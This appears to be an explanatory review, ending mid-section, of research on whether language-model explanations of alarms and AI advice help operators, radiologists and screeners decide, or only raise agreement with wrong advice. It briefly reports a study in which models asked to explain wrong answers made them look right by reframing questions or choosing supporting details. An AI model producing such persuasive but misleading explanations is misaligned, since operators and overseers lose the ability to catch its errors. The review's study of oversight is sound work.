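# Do AI-written explanations of alerts help or hurt operators under time pressure?

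## What an explained alert is and how help and harm are measured

An alert is a signal that something needs an operator's attention. In the control rooms of refineries, power stations and waterworks, it is usually called an alarm. Traditionally, an alarm is one short line on a screen showing a piece of equipment, a reading and a limit, and the operator works out the cause and chooses the response. A large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) can now add a paragraph that names a cause, gives reasons and recommends an action. At least one bank already does this for its fraud alerts, and researchers have built prototypes for industrial plants.

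An operator may have minutes or seconds to act, and reading the explanation takes some of that time. A less visible risk is that people follow a well-written explanation that is wrong. Few experiments combine trained operators, generated text and a deadline, so most of the evidence comes from studies with one or two of the three.

### One alarm, four versions

Take an invented case. Pump P-101 sends cooling water to a reactor, normally at about 120 cubic metres an hour, and an alarm sounds when the flow drops below 80. The screen could show any of these:

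- Bare alarm: "P-101 flow low, 62 m³/h."
- Recommendation alone: "P-101 flow low, 62 m³/h. Start standby pump P-102 and stop P-101."
- Recommendation with a confidence figure: the same text, then "Confidence 84%."
- Recommendation with an explanation: the same text, then "Flow has fallen from 118 to 62 m³/h in four minutes, and suction pressure and motor current have fallen with it. A blocked strainer at the pump inlet would produce this pattern, whereas a faulty flow meter would leave pressure and current unchanged. Running P-101 short of water can damage it."

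The bare alarm gives only the symptom. The recommendation adds what to do, and the confidence figure adds how likely that advice is to be right. Only the last version includes why the system gave that advice.

To measure the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to compare the explained alert with the recommendation alone. Comparing it with the bare alarm would combine the effect of the advice with the effect of the reasons for it. Even the comparison with the recommendation alone is slightly confounded here, because the explanation includes two readings (suction pressure and motor current) that the other operators would have to look up. If the explained group does better, the readings alone may be the cause.

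Those readings also make the advice easy to check, because the operator only has to look at the suction gauge. Checking advice can easily take too much time and effort compared with doing the task unaided. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes an experiment in which online workers solved mazes with AI help. Written turn-by-turn directions did nothing to stop them accepting wrong solutions, because following the directions was as much work as solving the maze.

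### How the text comes about

In most of these systems, one program raises the alert and another explains it. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, accounts that pass on the proceeds of fraud. A classifier scores each customer on 280 features, such as the ratio of recent to long-term inflows, and a score above 0.8 raises an alert. A second calculation works out how much each feature raised or lowered the score. A language model then receives the ten largest contributions, with instructions to cite nothing else. It turns a line like "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34" into "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline" for the analyst.

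The text takes 5.7 seconds per alert. In tests of three candidate models on 20 alerts, the most common errors were exaggerated contribution scores, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreadings of the ratio between money in and money out. The bank's analysts said the text saved them effort. They confirmed 89% of alerts as real mules, up from 61% under an older system of fixed rules, but the gain probably came from the new classifier. Nobody compared analysts with and without the text. The three analysts are trained staff reading generated text, but they share roughly a hundred cases a week and don't have to decide within seconds.

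*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) describes a system closer to the pump example. When a reading departs from normal, the process may have changed, the instrument may be failing, or something may have corrupted the number on its way to the screen. Statistical detectors choose among these causes. A language model then describes the chosen cause in at most 80 words, and automatic rules reject any text that names another cause, contains a number absent from the evidence or suggests an unsuitable check. A fixed template replaces rejected text.

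The results support leaving the diagnosis to the detectors. On 260 simulated incidents they picked the right cause 90% of the time, while four language models given the same evidence managed between 47% and 59%. In the 26 incidents where the detectors were wrong, however, every text that passed the rules stated the wrong cause, because the rules require the text to state the cause the detectors chose. There was also a trade-off between speed and detail. The smallest model needed about a quarter of a second, but only 14% of its texts quoted a measurement, and many were as vague as "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process". The largest model quoted a measurement in 65% of its texts but took 15 seconds, which is a long delay when a pump is running dry. Klymenko did not test any of these texts on operators.

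Other prototypes differ mainly in where the facts come from. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024) diagnoses faults from readings that violate the equations of a physical model of the equipment, then uses a language model to put the diagnosis into words. The demonstration used a faulty sensor in a molten sodium facility. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) draws on a plant's own table of faults and required actions. *S2S-FDD* (2026) instead turns sensor signals into verbal summaries so that a language model can take part in the diagnosis itself.

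When one system raises an alert and another writes the explanation, the explanation can be convincing without reflecting the reason for the alert. *How good is my story?* (2024) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to its reader, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the workings of the model it explains. Suppose the pump alarm came from a detector that had reacted to an odd valve position, and the language model, working from a maintenance manual, wrote about the strainer. An engineer might find the strainer explanation sensible, but it would not be the reason for the alert. An operator who checked the suction gauge would be testing the explanation, not the detector. Readers may not even check the explanation. Earlier work summarised in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely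 examining their accuracy or logic.

Faithfulness does not make the alert right, either. Klymenko's 26 wrong verdicts could all have had faithful explanations.

### What to measure

Accuracy is the share of the operator's final decisions that are correct, after they have accepted or rejected the advice. Response time is the time from when the alert appears to when the operator acts, including reading time. Workload is the mental effort the task demands, which researchers usually measure with a self-rated questionnaire called NASA-TLX.

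Situation awareness has three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. At the pump, an operator would see that flow and suction pressure are both falling, realise that the inlet is blocked, and expect the reactor to warm up if nothing changes. An operator can press the right button without any of this by doing what the screen recommends, but may then not know what to do when the next alarm sounds.

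Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help, whereas reliance is the behaviour of following its advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, underreliance is rejecting right advice, and calibrated reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

One of these outcomes can change without the others. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators performed four simulated tasks at once and could hand each one over to automation. The more they used the automation, the better they scored, but their workload ratings did not change.

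### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for reliance

Trust ratings are easy to collect, but they are only weakly related to how much people use a system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave a good reason to collect them. They concluded from earlier studies that trust guides reliance, so people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they do not. But Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research and found that the average correlation between trust and use across people was "quite low". When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as actual use.

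Among the Army aviators, neither a general inclination to trust technology nor the ratings they gave after each trial predicted how much they used the automation, though a sample of 17 is too small to rule out a modest link. Workload did predict whether they accepted an on-screen prompt to switch the automation on. Workload ratings averaged about 21 when they accepted and 16 when they did not. This matters for alarms because operators especially need to be selective about advice when they are busy. The study had trained operators and a heavy task load, but its prompts came without explanations.

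The link looks stronger in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where trust scores correlated at 0.43 with following the AI's advice, though that explains less than 20% of the variation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment that appears to share the same data, people with higher trust used the AI's explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant described the mechanism: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". In a control room, the equivalent would be relying more on the explanation and checking the gauges less, but the correlations are small and fact-checking is very different from running a plant.

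Suppose, though, that trust predicted following perfectly. It would still be the wrong measure, because following is only good when the advice is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and came to much the same view: ratings of trust and confidence do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. (Twenty of the 22 used lay people, so the field knows little about experts in any case.)

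Confidence ratings have a similar defect. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that written explanations of energy forecasts raised readers' stated confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. The readers were language models, so this is a warning about the measure more than evidence about people.

### Two ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure based on what people do. A participant decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and decides again. Cases where the first decision already matches the advice drop out, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The remaining cases give two ratios:

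- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which they switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which they kept their own answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on each. A person who always obeys the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and the scores are reversed for a person who always ignores it.

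In their experiment, 199 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, while the others also saw the review's most influential words highlighted. With the highlighting, switching to right advice rose from 29.6% to 38.9%. Resistance to wrong advice went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

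The gain in switching should be treated with some caution because it is right at the usual threshold of statistical significance and participants were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews. The finding about trust is more solid. Participants who trusted the AI more switched to right advice more often but resisted wrong advice less often, so a higher trust score could accompany either better or worse decisions. The study did not include trained operators, generated text or a deadline.

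Other explanations may weaken resistance to wrong advice more. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to switch to right advice more often than explanations that listed features did. But people who saw the examples were also less able to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. The study needed both ratios to show this, because each measures only one of these effects.

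Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked participants for a first decision before showing them the advice. This is hard to apply to control rooms, where an operator facing the pump alarm sees the reading and the advice together and has no time to decide beforehand. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that deciding first may itself reduce overreliance, in which case laboratory figures for resistance are probably too high. They suggest estimating the first decision from people who did the same task without advice, which is also an approximation but doesn't change the task.

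### A hundred alerts

Explanations can also do harm that accuracy doesn't show. Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 alerts that each need a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to switch pumps, and is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, operators follow 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 95% and 90%. Because there are only two answers, operators who reject wrong advice decide correctly, so they get 78 decisions right in both cases. But with explanations, they follow wrong advice 18 times instead of 10.

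| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 2 |
| **Correct decisions** | **78** | **78** |
| Right advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 | 18 |

Accuracy is 78% either way, but the number of AI errors that get past the operator has risen from 10 to 18. Whether that is a bad trade depends on the plant. Switching pumps needlessly may do very little harm, whereas dismissing a real loss of cooling because the screen showed a flow meter fault could do a great deal. Operators also now agree with the AI 94 times instead of 78, which a careless evaluator might count as success. Accuracy would have been 80% if they had followed the AI every time.

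The tie depends on how often the AI is right. The change in accuracy equals the AI's accuracy times the rise in following right advice, minus its error rate times the rise in following wrong advice. Here that is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 percentage points. The same change in behaviour would raise accuracy by 7.5 points with an AI that is right 95% of the time, and lower it by 15 points with one that is right half the time. Schemmer and colleagues chose their reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. That is a sensible way to collect enough errors, but it makes their overall accuracy results a poor guide to a plant with a better system.

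The two ratios also depend on operators' first decisions. In this example, operators are initially right on 60 of the 80 alerts where the AI is right and on 14 of the 20 where it is wrong, and they change their minds only when the AI disagrees with them. With explanations, they switch to right advice in 16 of 20 cases (80%), up from 8 (40%). They resist wrong advice in 2 of 14 cases (14%), down from 10 (71%). These two large effects cancel out, so overall accuracy does not change.

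In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but the experiment gives no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice also did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

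### Three positions

Some people want alerts to include explanations so that operators can check the advice against the plant, which should raise both ratios. Others think fluent explanations persuade more than they inform, so they expect operators to accept more advice, both right and wrong, as in the example of the hundred alerts. A third group wants less text on the screen in an emergency, because an operator with seconds to act loses some of them to reading, however good the explanation is.

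## The case for explaining: operators can check the system's reasoning

An operator who sees only "Start standby pump P-102 and stop P-101" can follow the recommendation or work out from scratch what is wrong with the pump. Following it blindly lets every error through, and redoing the diagnosis takes as long as it would have without any advice. If the screen also gives a blocked strainer as the reason, the operator can check the suction gauge. If the gauge reads normal, that diagnosis is probably wrong, and the operator knows which step failed and can look at the flow meter instead.

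The argument fails when checking takes as much effort as solving the problem, as with the maze directions. When checking is easier, advocates think explanations help most with systems that are usually right. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its human supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. After months of good advice, few operators will redo a diagnosis, but they may still glance at a gauge that the explanation mentions.

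Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, use the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to show what can happen when operators cannot see what a system is doing. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It worked silently, and neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned it. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered it, and the pilots fought a system they could not understand. If they had known the software was reacting to a sensor reading, they could have questioned the reading.

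The crashes are stronger evidence against hiding automation from pilots than for giving them paragraph-length explanations. Boeing had considered an indicator light for MCAS failures, and a light or a few words might have given the pilots much of what they needed.

### The three-level model

Human-factors researchers call the principle automation transparency, which means that operators can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Designers of remote-controlled machines use "transparent" to mean the opposite, a system so smooth that its user forgets it is there.

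The best-known guide to designing for this is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises its three levels, which roughly follow the levels of situation awareness. At the pump they might look like this:

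- Level 1, goals and proposed actions: "Restore cooling flow by starting P-102."
- Level 2, the reasoning behind the advice: "Suction pressure has fallen with the flow, so the strainer is probably blocked."
- Level 3, the projected outcome and its uncertainty: "Flow should recover within a minute. Confidence 84%."

A recommendation alone stays at level 1, and most of what a language model adds to an alert belongs at level 2.

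In experiments, however, designers have mostly shown these levels with graphics. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 transparency experiments, eight of them based on SAT. One display for monitoring a robot required little reading. It used a battery indicator for the robot's status, a numbered icon for its next waypoint, and a clock to show that saving time was the priority. A red box beside the clock indicated a predicted loss of time.

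Several experiments found that greater transparency led participants to accept more of a system's right proposals and reject more of its wrong ones, with no rise in workload, as advocates of explanation predict. But 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts. Only four used people with relevant expertise, and in two of those the experts were ordinary car drivers.

One experiment in the review did test written messages. People supervised a robot that reported what it was doing, and the more informative messages raised workload without improving situation awareness or performance. Oddly, the increase was mainly in ratings of physical demand, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

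The evidence for SAT is weaker than its popularity suggests. Skraaning and colleagues found that performance did not reliably improve from one level to the next, and that effects on situation awareness were few and small. Designers also disagreed about which information belonged at which level, so two displays at "level 2" might have little in common. The experiments give some support for showing operators more information, but they do not establish that these three levels are the right way to divide it.

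### Three experiments with reactor crews

Licensed reactor operators are much more like the people who would read an explained alarm. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

The first two concerned the many small automatic devices that act on individual parts of a plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe five kinds:

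- Interlocks block actions that would be unsafe at that moment.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature, pressure or power.
- Limitations keep the plant within its normal operating values.
- Protections do the same for safety-critical values.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

An operator may see a valve close without seeing which of these devices closed it. The experimental displays showed automatic activity next to the affected component, and dedicated displays let operators follow controllers and programs in detail. Verbal messages also described what the automation was doing.

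According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews using these displays responded faster to both minor and major upsets, noticed more process deviations, achieved more of their operating goals and found the work less demanding. These are large practical benefits for trained operators running a plant in real time.

Most of the new information was about what the automation was doing, though, and only some of it gave reasons. In the first experiment, the messages gave the failure but not its cause, and situation awareness did not improve. In the second, crews rated their awareness higher when the messages included the cause than when they named only the failed equipment or when there were no messages. Of the three experiments' results, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of giving a reason, and it favours giving one.

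However, the crews rated their own awareness using a questionnaire called SART, which Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect measures people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The messages also came from conventional plant automation, so we can infer little from the finding about what happens when a language model gives a plausible but wrong cause.

The automation did much more in the third experiment. It took the plant from a cold start to 50% power while the crew watched and helped when something failed. Some crews had two extra displays that showed the current step, any alerts, upcoming actions and a history of what the automation had done. The other crews had to infer all this from the plant's readings.

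The displays did not improve crews' situation awareness or workload, or help them achieve their goals. Crews who had the displays also noticed fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending transparency from small devices to automation that acts as an agent. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest instead that the crews could not watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. It is hard to tell which is right because the operators had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, and the experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity.

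The point about separate displays is a concern for anyone designing explained alerts, because operators have to look away from the plant to read a paragraph in a side panel. This is true even though a language model that diagnoses one pump is very different from an agent that starts up a reactor.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe warn that showing operators all the inner workings of advanced automation would almost certainly overload them. They point out that electronic stability control saves many lives by silently correcting skids, without the driver needing to understand it. For systems too complex to understand fully, they propose giving operators a simplified rationale that justifies a decision without showing how the system works. Generated text fits that description well, but in 2020 they knew of no established method for designing such explanations.

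### Less checking, same accuracy

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* that people who saw more of a system's reasoning checked it less. This matters because the case for explaining depends mainly on operators checking.

Participants had to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, with advice from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. One group saw a more transparent version of the aid than the other. Financial incentives made some decisions riskier than others. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but doing so cost them money, much as an operator loses time by opening another display.

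Greater transparency reduced use of the calculator but did not make decisions more accurate or change workload. Only participants with the less transparent aid took longer over high-risk decisions.

Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, and they may be right. If the display showed why a vehicle was the best choice, participants could judge the advice by eye and needed the calculator less. But participants may also have found the display convincing and stopped looking for errors. As in the example of the hundred alerts, unchanged accuracy does not rule this out.

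People did reject wrong advice more often when more money was at stake. They also used the calculator more and reported a higher workload. Operators in a real emergency have a lot at stake, so they may be more motivated to check advice than most experimental participants, but they have less time.

Other experiments with the same kind of task had results more favorable to transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) and *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* both report more accurate use of advice, faster correct decisions and lower workload. In the second experiment, participants whose trust did not match the aid's performance also got a prompt to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not improve their accuracy. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues again found that transparency improved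 accuracy, and that letting people choose how much of it they saw was no better than a fixed setting.

So Loft and colleagues' experiment, in which accuracy did not improve, looks like the exception for this task. But the experiments all used simulated missions with purpose-built displays, and none tested text from a language model.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The best recent result for generated text comes from medicine. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, for a total of 2,020 assessments.

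One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, which was already an old model by then. The first of these saw only a diagnosis, the second saw a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified), and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy changes below are relative to the group without AI.

| | Diagnosis alone | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
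|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of advice | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for its first choice | 80% |
| Change in radiologists' accuracy | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Right diagnosis followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(Where there is a range, the figure depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

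Only the step-by-step group clearly outperformed the radiologists without AI. It also outperformed the group that saw a diagnosis alone by 7.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true difference could be tiny or large. The diagnosis-alone responses often included a sentence or two of justification, so this comparison may understate how much reasons add to a diagnosis with no justification.

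One case shows how the format could matter. A 59-year-old woman, blind in one eye for years, had a mass behind that eye and signs of cancer elsewhere. The step-by-step version connected the long blindness with the tumours and correctly concluded that she had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The differential diagnosis put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma among its five candidates. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what might be missing from it.

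The researchers attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists being better able to judge whether the model was right. They were better able to do so than with the differential diagnosis, which led them to give the model's wrong answer most of the time. But step-by-step reasoning did not help them catch more errors than the diagnosis alone. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave its answer in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25.0% or 30.6% with the diagnosis alone.

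When the diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was sound and 94.0% of the time if it contained errors. If they had been judging the advice by checking each step, they should have agreed less often when the reasoning was faulty. This is some evidence against the theory that people catch errors by finding the faulty step, but it isn't conclusive, because an expert can spot a bad step and still recognise the right diagnosis.

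Part of the improvement came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the number of cases it got right from 15 to 16 out of 20. One more right answer, followed about nine times in ten, could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects, with mixed results. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the diagnosis-alone group's odds of a right answer. But the step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit when they kept only the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this second analysis discards the cases where the support made the most difference, but those are also the cases where the groups received advice of different quality.

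The model alone outscored every group of radiologists, so those who saw its step-by-step reasoning would have done better by accepting all its diagnoses. They rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, but their scores imply that they then found the right one no more than about half the time. Similarly, an operator who correctly doubts the strainer theory may still not know what is wrong with the pump.

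This is still a good result for trained professionals reading generated text, although the radiologists found the three kinds of advice about equally helpful. But they had no deadline, only a required minimum of ten seconds per case.

### From the reading room to the control room

At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, 189 words take 47 seconds to read and 63 words take 16. An operator with a pump running short of water may not have the extra half minute that a radiologist can easily spare, and can start checking the system's reasoning only after reading it.

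In the radiology data, the benefit may depend on having enough time. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time, the length of the advice and the length of the radiologists' answers, the step-by-step group's lead over the group without AI shrank from 12.2 to 4.6 points. This adjustment is hard to interpret because longer text is part of what the step-by-step group received. A proper test would give radiologists the same cases with a deadline.

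The nuclear experiments are better evidence about speed, because crews running a simulated plant responded faster when they could see what its automatic devices were doing. But operators already looking at a pump can understand a symbol beside it in a moment, whereas they must read a paragraph from the beginning, usually somewhere else on the screen. The faster responses are therefore a good reason to show the automation's activity on the plant display, but only a weak reason to describe it in prose.

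Checking an explanation also takes more work in some settings than in others. The radiologists had the images and the case description in front of them, so they could immediately compare a claim about a liver mass with the scan. An operator may have to open another display to find the suction pressure. The case for explanations is strongest when the text is short and names a reading the operator can already see.

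Some engineers assume that plain language makes an operator's job easier. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a test rig they built to imitate a small nuclear reactor, with electric heaters in place of fuel. A simulation forecasts how the rig will behave, and GPT-4o answers operators' questions using the forecast and the live readings. They write that the natural language interface "reduces cognitive load" and that the assistant is particularly valuable for time-critical decisions.

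They measured neither of these things, and they report no operator trials, workload ratings or response times. Their main evidence is a single worked example, in which someone asks what will happen if the idle rig has to produce power. GPT-4o's reply is about 400 words long and would take an operator around 100 seconds to read.

The reply is also less useful than Lim and colleagues suggest. They credit GPT-4o with recommending control-rod movements in 5% steps with 30-second holds, but the reply they print only advises moving the rod gradually. More seriously, it compares the idle rig's current temperatures with those forecast for after the power increase, and calls the current ones "significantly lower than expected, indicating insufficient heat generation". They were lower because nobody had increased the power yet. An operator who skimmed that sentence could easily go looking for a fault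 that did not exist.

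## The case against: fluent reasons win agreement without improving decisions

GPT-4o's reply about the idle rig presented a bad diagnosis much as a competent engineer would present a good one. It compared a reading with a target, pointed out the gap and named a cause. Critics of explained alerts think busy operators respond to that form more than to the content. A coherent explanation connects facts that operators would otherwise have to piece together themselves, so its conclusion feels justified before anyone has tested it. An operator with other alarms waiting may never test it.

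*To Trust or to Think* (2021) uses dual-process theory to explain the problem: people make most decisions using quick mental shortcuts, and one shortcut is to take the presence of reasons as a sign of quality. This works fairly well between people. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, cite research in which the explanations people gave each other spread right answers more than wrong ones, mainly because people gave richer explanations for right answers. They report no such difference in richness between an AI's explanations of right and wrong diagnoses.

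A colleague's thin, halting explanation is a warning that the colleague may be wrong, but a language model seldom explains itself that way. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that models asked to explain a wrong answer could make it look right, often by reframing the question or choosing details that supported the answer.

Operators who take such reasons as a sign of quality will accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

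### Two and a half minutes per proposal

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues describe a field experiment with AI-generated text, a time limit and some participants who actually do the job. It took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for start-ups with a social purpose. The researchers picked 48 proposals at random from the 531 entries to a 2024 health challenge, and 228 people made 3,002 decisions about which should advance to the next round. Of these people, 72 were Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates.

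Each person worked in two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with written reasons. GPT-4 judged every proposal on five criteria and wrote about 200 words of reasons for each criterion. Reading all five rationales would take about four minutes, but the timer counted down from two and a half, so people can't have read them all, let alone the proposal. Those who had the reasons took no longer than anyone else, so any time they spent on the reasons came out of their time for the proposal.

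| | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when the AI said reject | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| Agreed when the AI said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Decision quality, judged against experts (2025 analysis) | baseline | better than no AI | better than no AI, no better than the recommendation alone |

(People in the "no AI" column never saw the AI's verdict. The figures show how often they happened to reach the same one.)

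Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and adding the reasons raised it by only 2 more. Later summaries of the experiment often emphasize the 19-point figure, but it measures the effect of AI advice in general and provides almost no evidence about explanations.

The reasons had a larger effect on subjective criteria than on factual ones. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, such as its quality, people followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if they had the reasons. On factual criteria, such as whether the start-up had a prototype, the reasons made no significant difference. This fits the critics' account, because screeners can check the application for a prototype but have no similar way to check whether an idea is good enough.

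It also limits what we can learn from the experiment about control rooms. The pump explanation contains both a factual claim that an operator can check ("Suction pressure has fallen") and something closer to a judgement ("A blocked strainer would produce this pattern").

Most of these people were not professionals, but Lane and colleagues found the same effects in experts and non-experts, with no sign that Solve's own staff and judges were harder to sway. Experienced operators might still be harder to sway, because they may know exactly how a pump behaves when its strainer blocks, whereas even an expert can only guess at a start-up's prospects.

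The mouse-tracking results were somewhat encouraging for advocates of explanation. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds, people who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they saw its reasons. Perhaps the reasons gave them something to check, or perhaps people who already disagreed went looking for support.

### How an advantage became an oversight problem

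Lane and colleagues have changed their account of this experiment since the first version in 2024. The main outcome in that version was whether people passed or failed a proposal, and those with AI advice failed proposals 9 points more often. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of that version from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, called AI "a source of rigor" and described the written reasons as particularly effective because people were more likely to follow advice that came with them.

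But rejecting more proposals is rigorous only if the extra ones deserved rejection, and agreement with the AI doesn't show whether they did. Lane and colleagues had set GPT-4's pass mark to screen out more than half the entries, and they called the threshold somewhat arbitrary. Agreeing with a strict adviser makes people stricter, whether or not the adviser is right. This first version of the paper, which had a question mark in its title, did warn that reasons could lead people to accept the AI's conclusions uncritically.

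The later versions compare people's decisions with those of experts who evaluated the proposals in depth. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. People who saw reasons complied more than people who saw the recommendation alone, but their decisions were no better. The abstract gives no figures for decision quality in any group, so a small difference either way remains possible. The participants and proposals were the same as before, but the apparent advantage of giving reasons disappeared once the researchers measured whether following the AI was a good idea.

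Their 2026 version reaches a harsher conclusion, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*: "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Evaluators who saw the reasons rejected more proposals that the expert panel wanted to advance, and overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. Wright calls all 228 evaluators experienced, but more than two thirds were students or recent graduates.

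The quoted sentence could mean that explained advice was no better than having no AI, or only that the explanation added nothing to the advice. Okoone, a consultancy, takes it the first way in its summary, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, writing that the explanation "removed that improvement". The second reading is safer because it is the only one the 2025 abstract supports. Either way, there was no measured benefit from reading the explanations.

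The benchmark was the opinion of four experts, according to Okoone, and nobody knows which rejected ideas would have succeeded. Decisions in control rooms are easier to check, because engineers can usually find out afterwards whether a strainer was blocked.

It is harder to say which way operators would err. Okoone gives two explanations for why people were so ready to follow a rejection. They give negative information more weight, and rejecting is the easier choice because it commits nobody to anything. At the pump, giving more weight to bad news would make an operator quick to believe in a real fault, but preferring the easier choice would make the same operator quick to believe the flow meter was faulty and the alarm false.

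### Neutral text and the hard sell

More persuasive text does not necessarily do more harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 online participants. Half predicted whether people earned above a certain income, and half whether school students would pass a class. Each participant saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw the prediction alone. The other three also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

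Accuracy did not measurably differ between the four groups, but how often people followed the AI did, in a different order than the researchers had predicted. People followed it significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. Somewhat persuasive explanations had a weaker effect that could be chance, and reliance tapered off with the extreme ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

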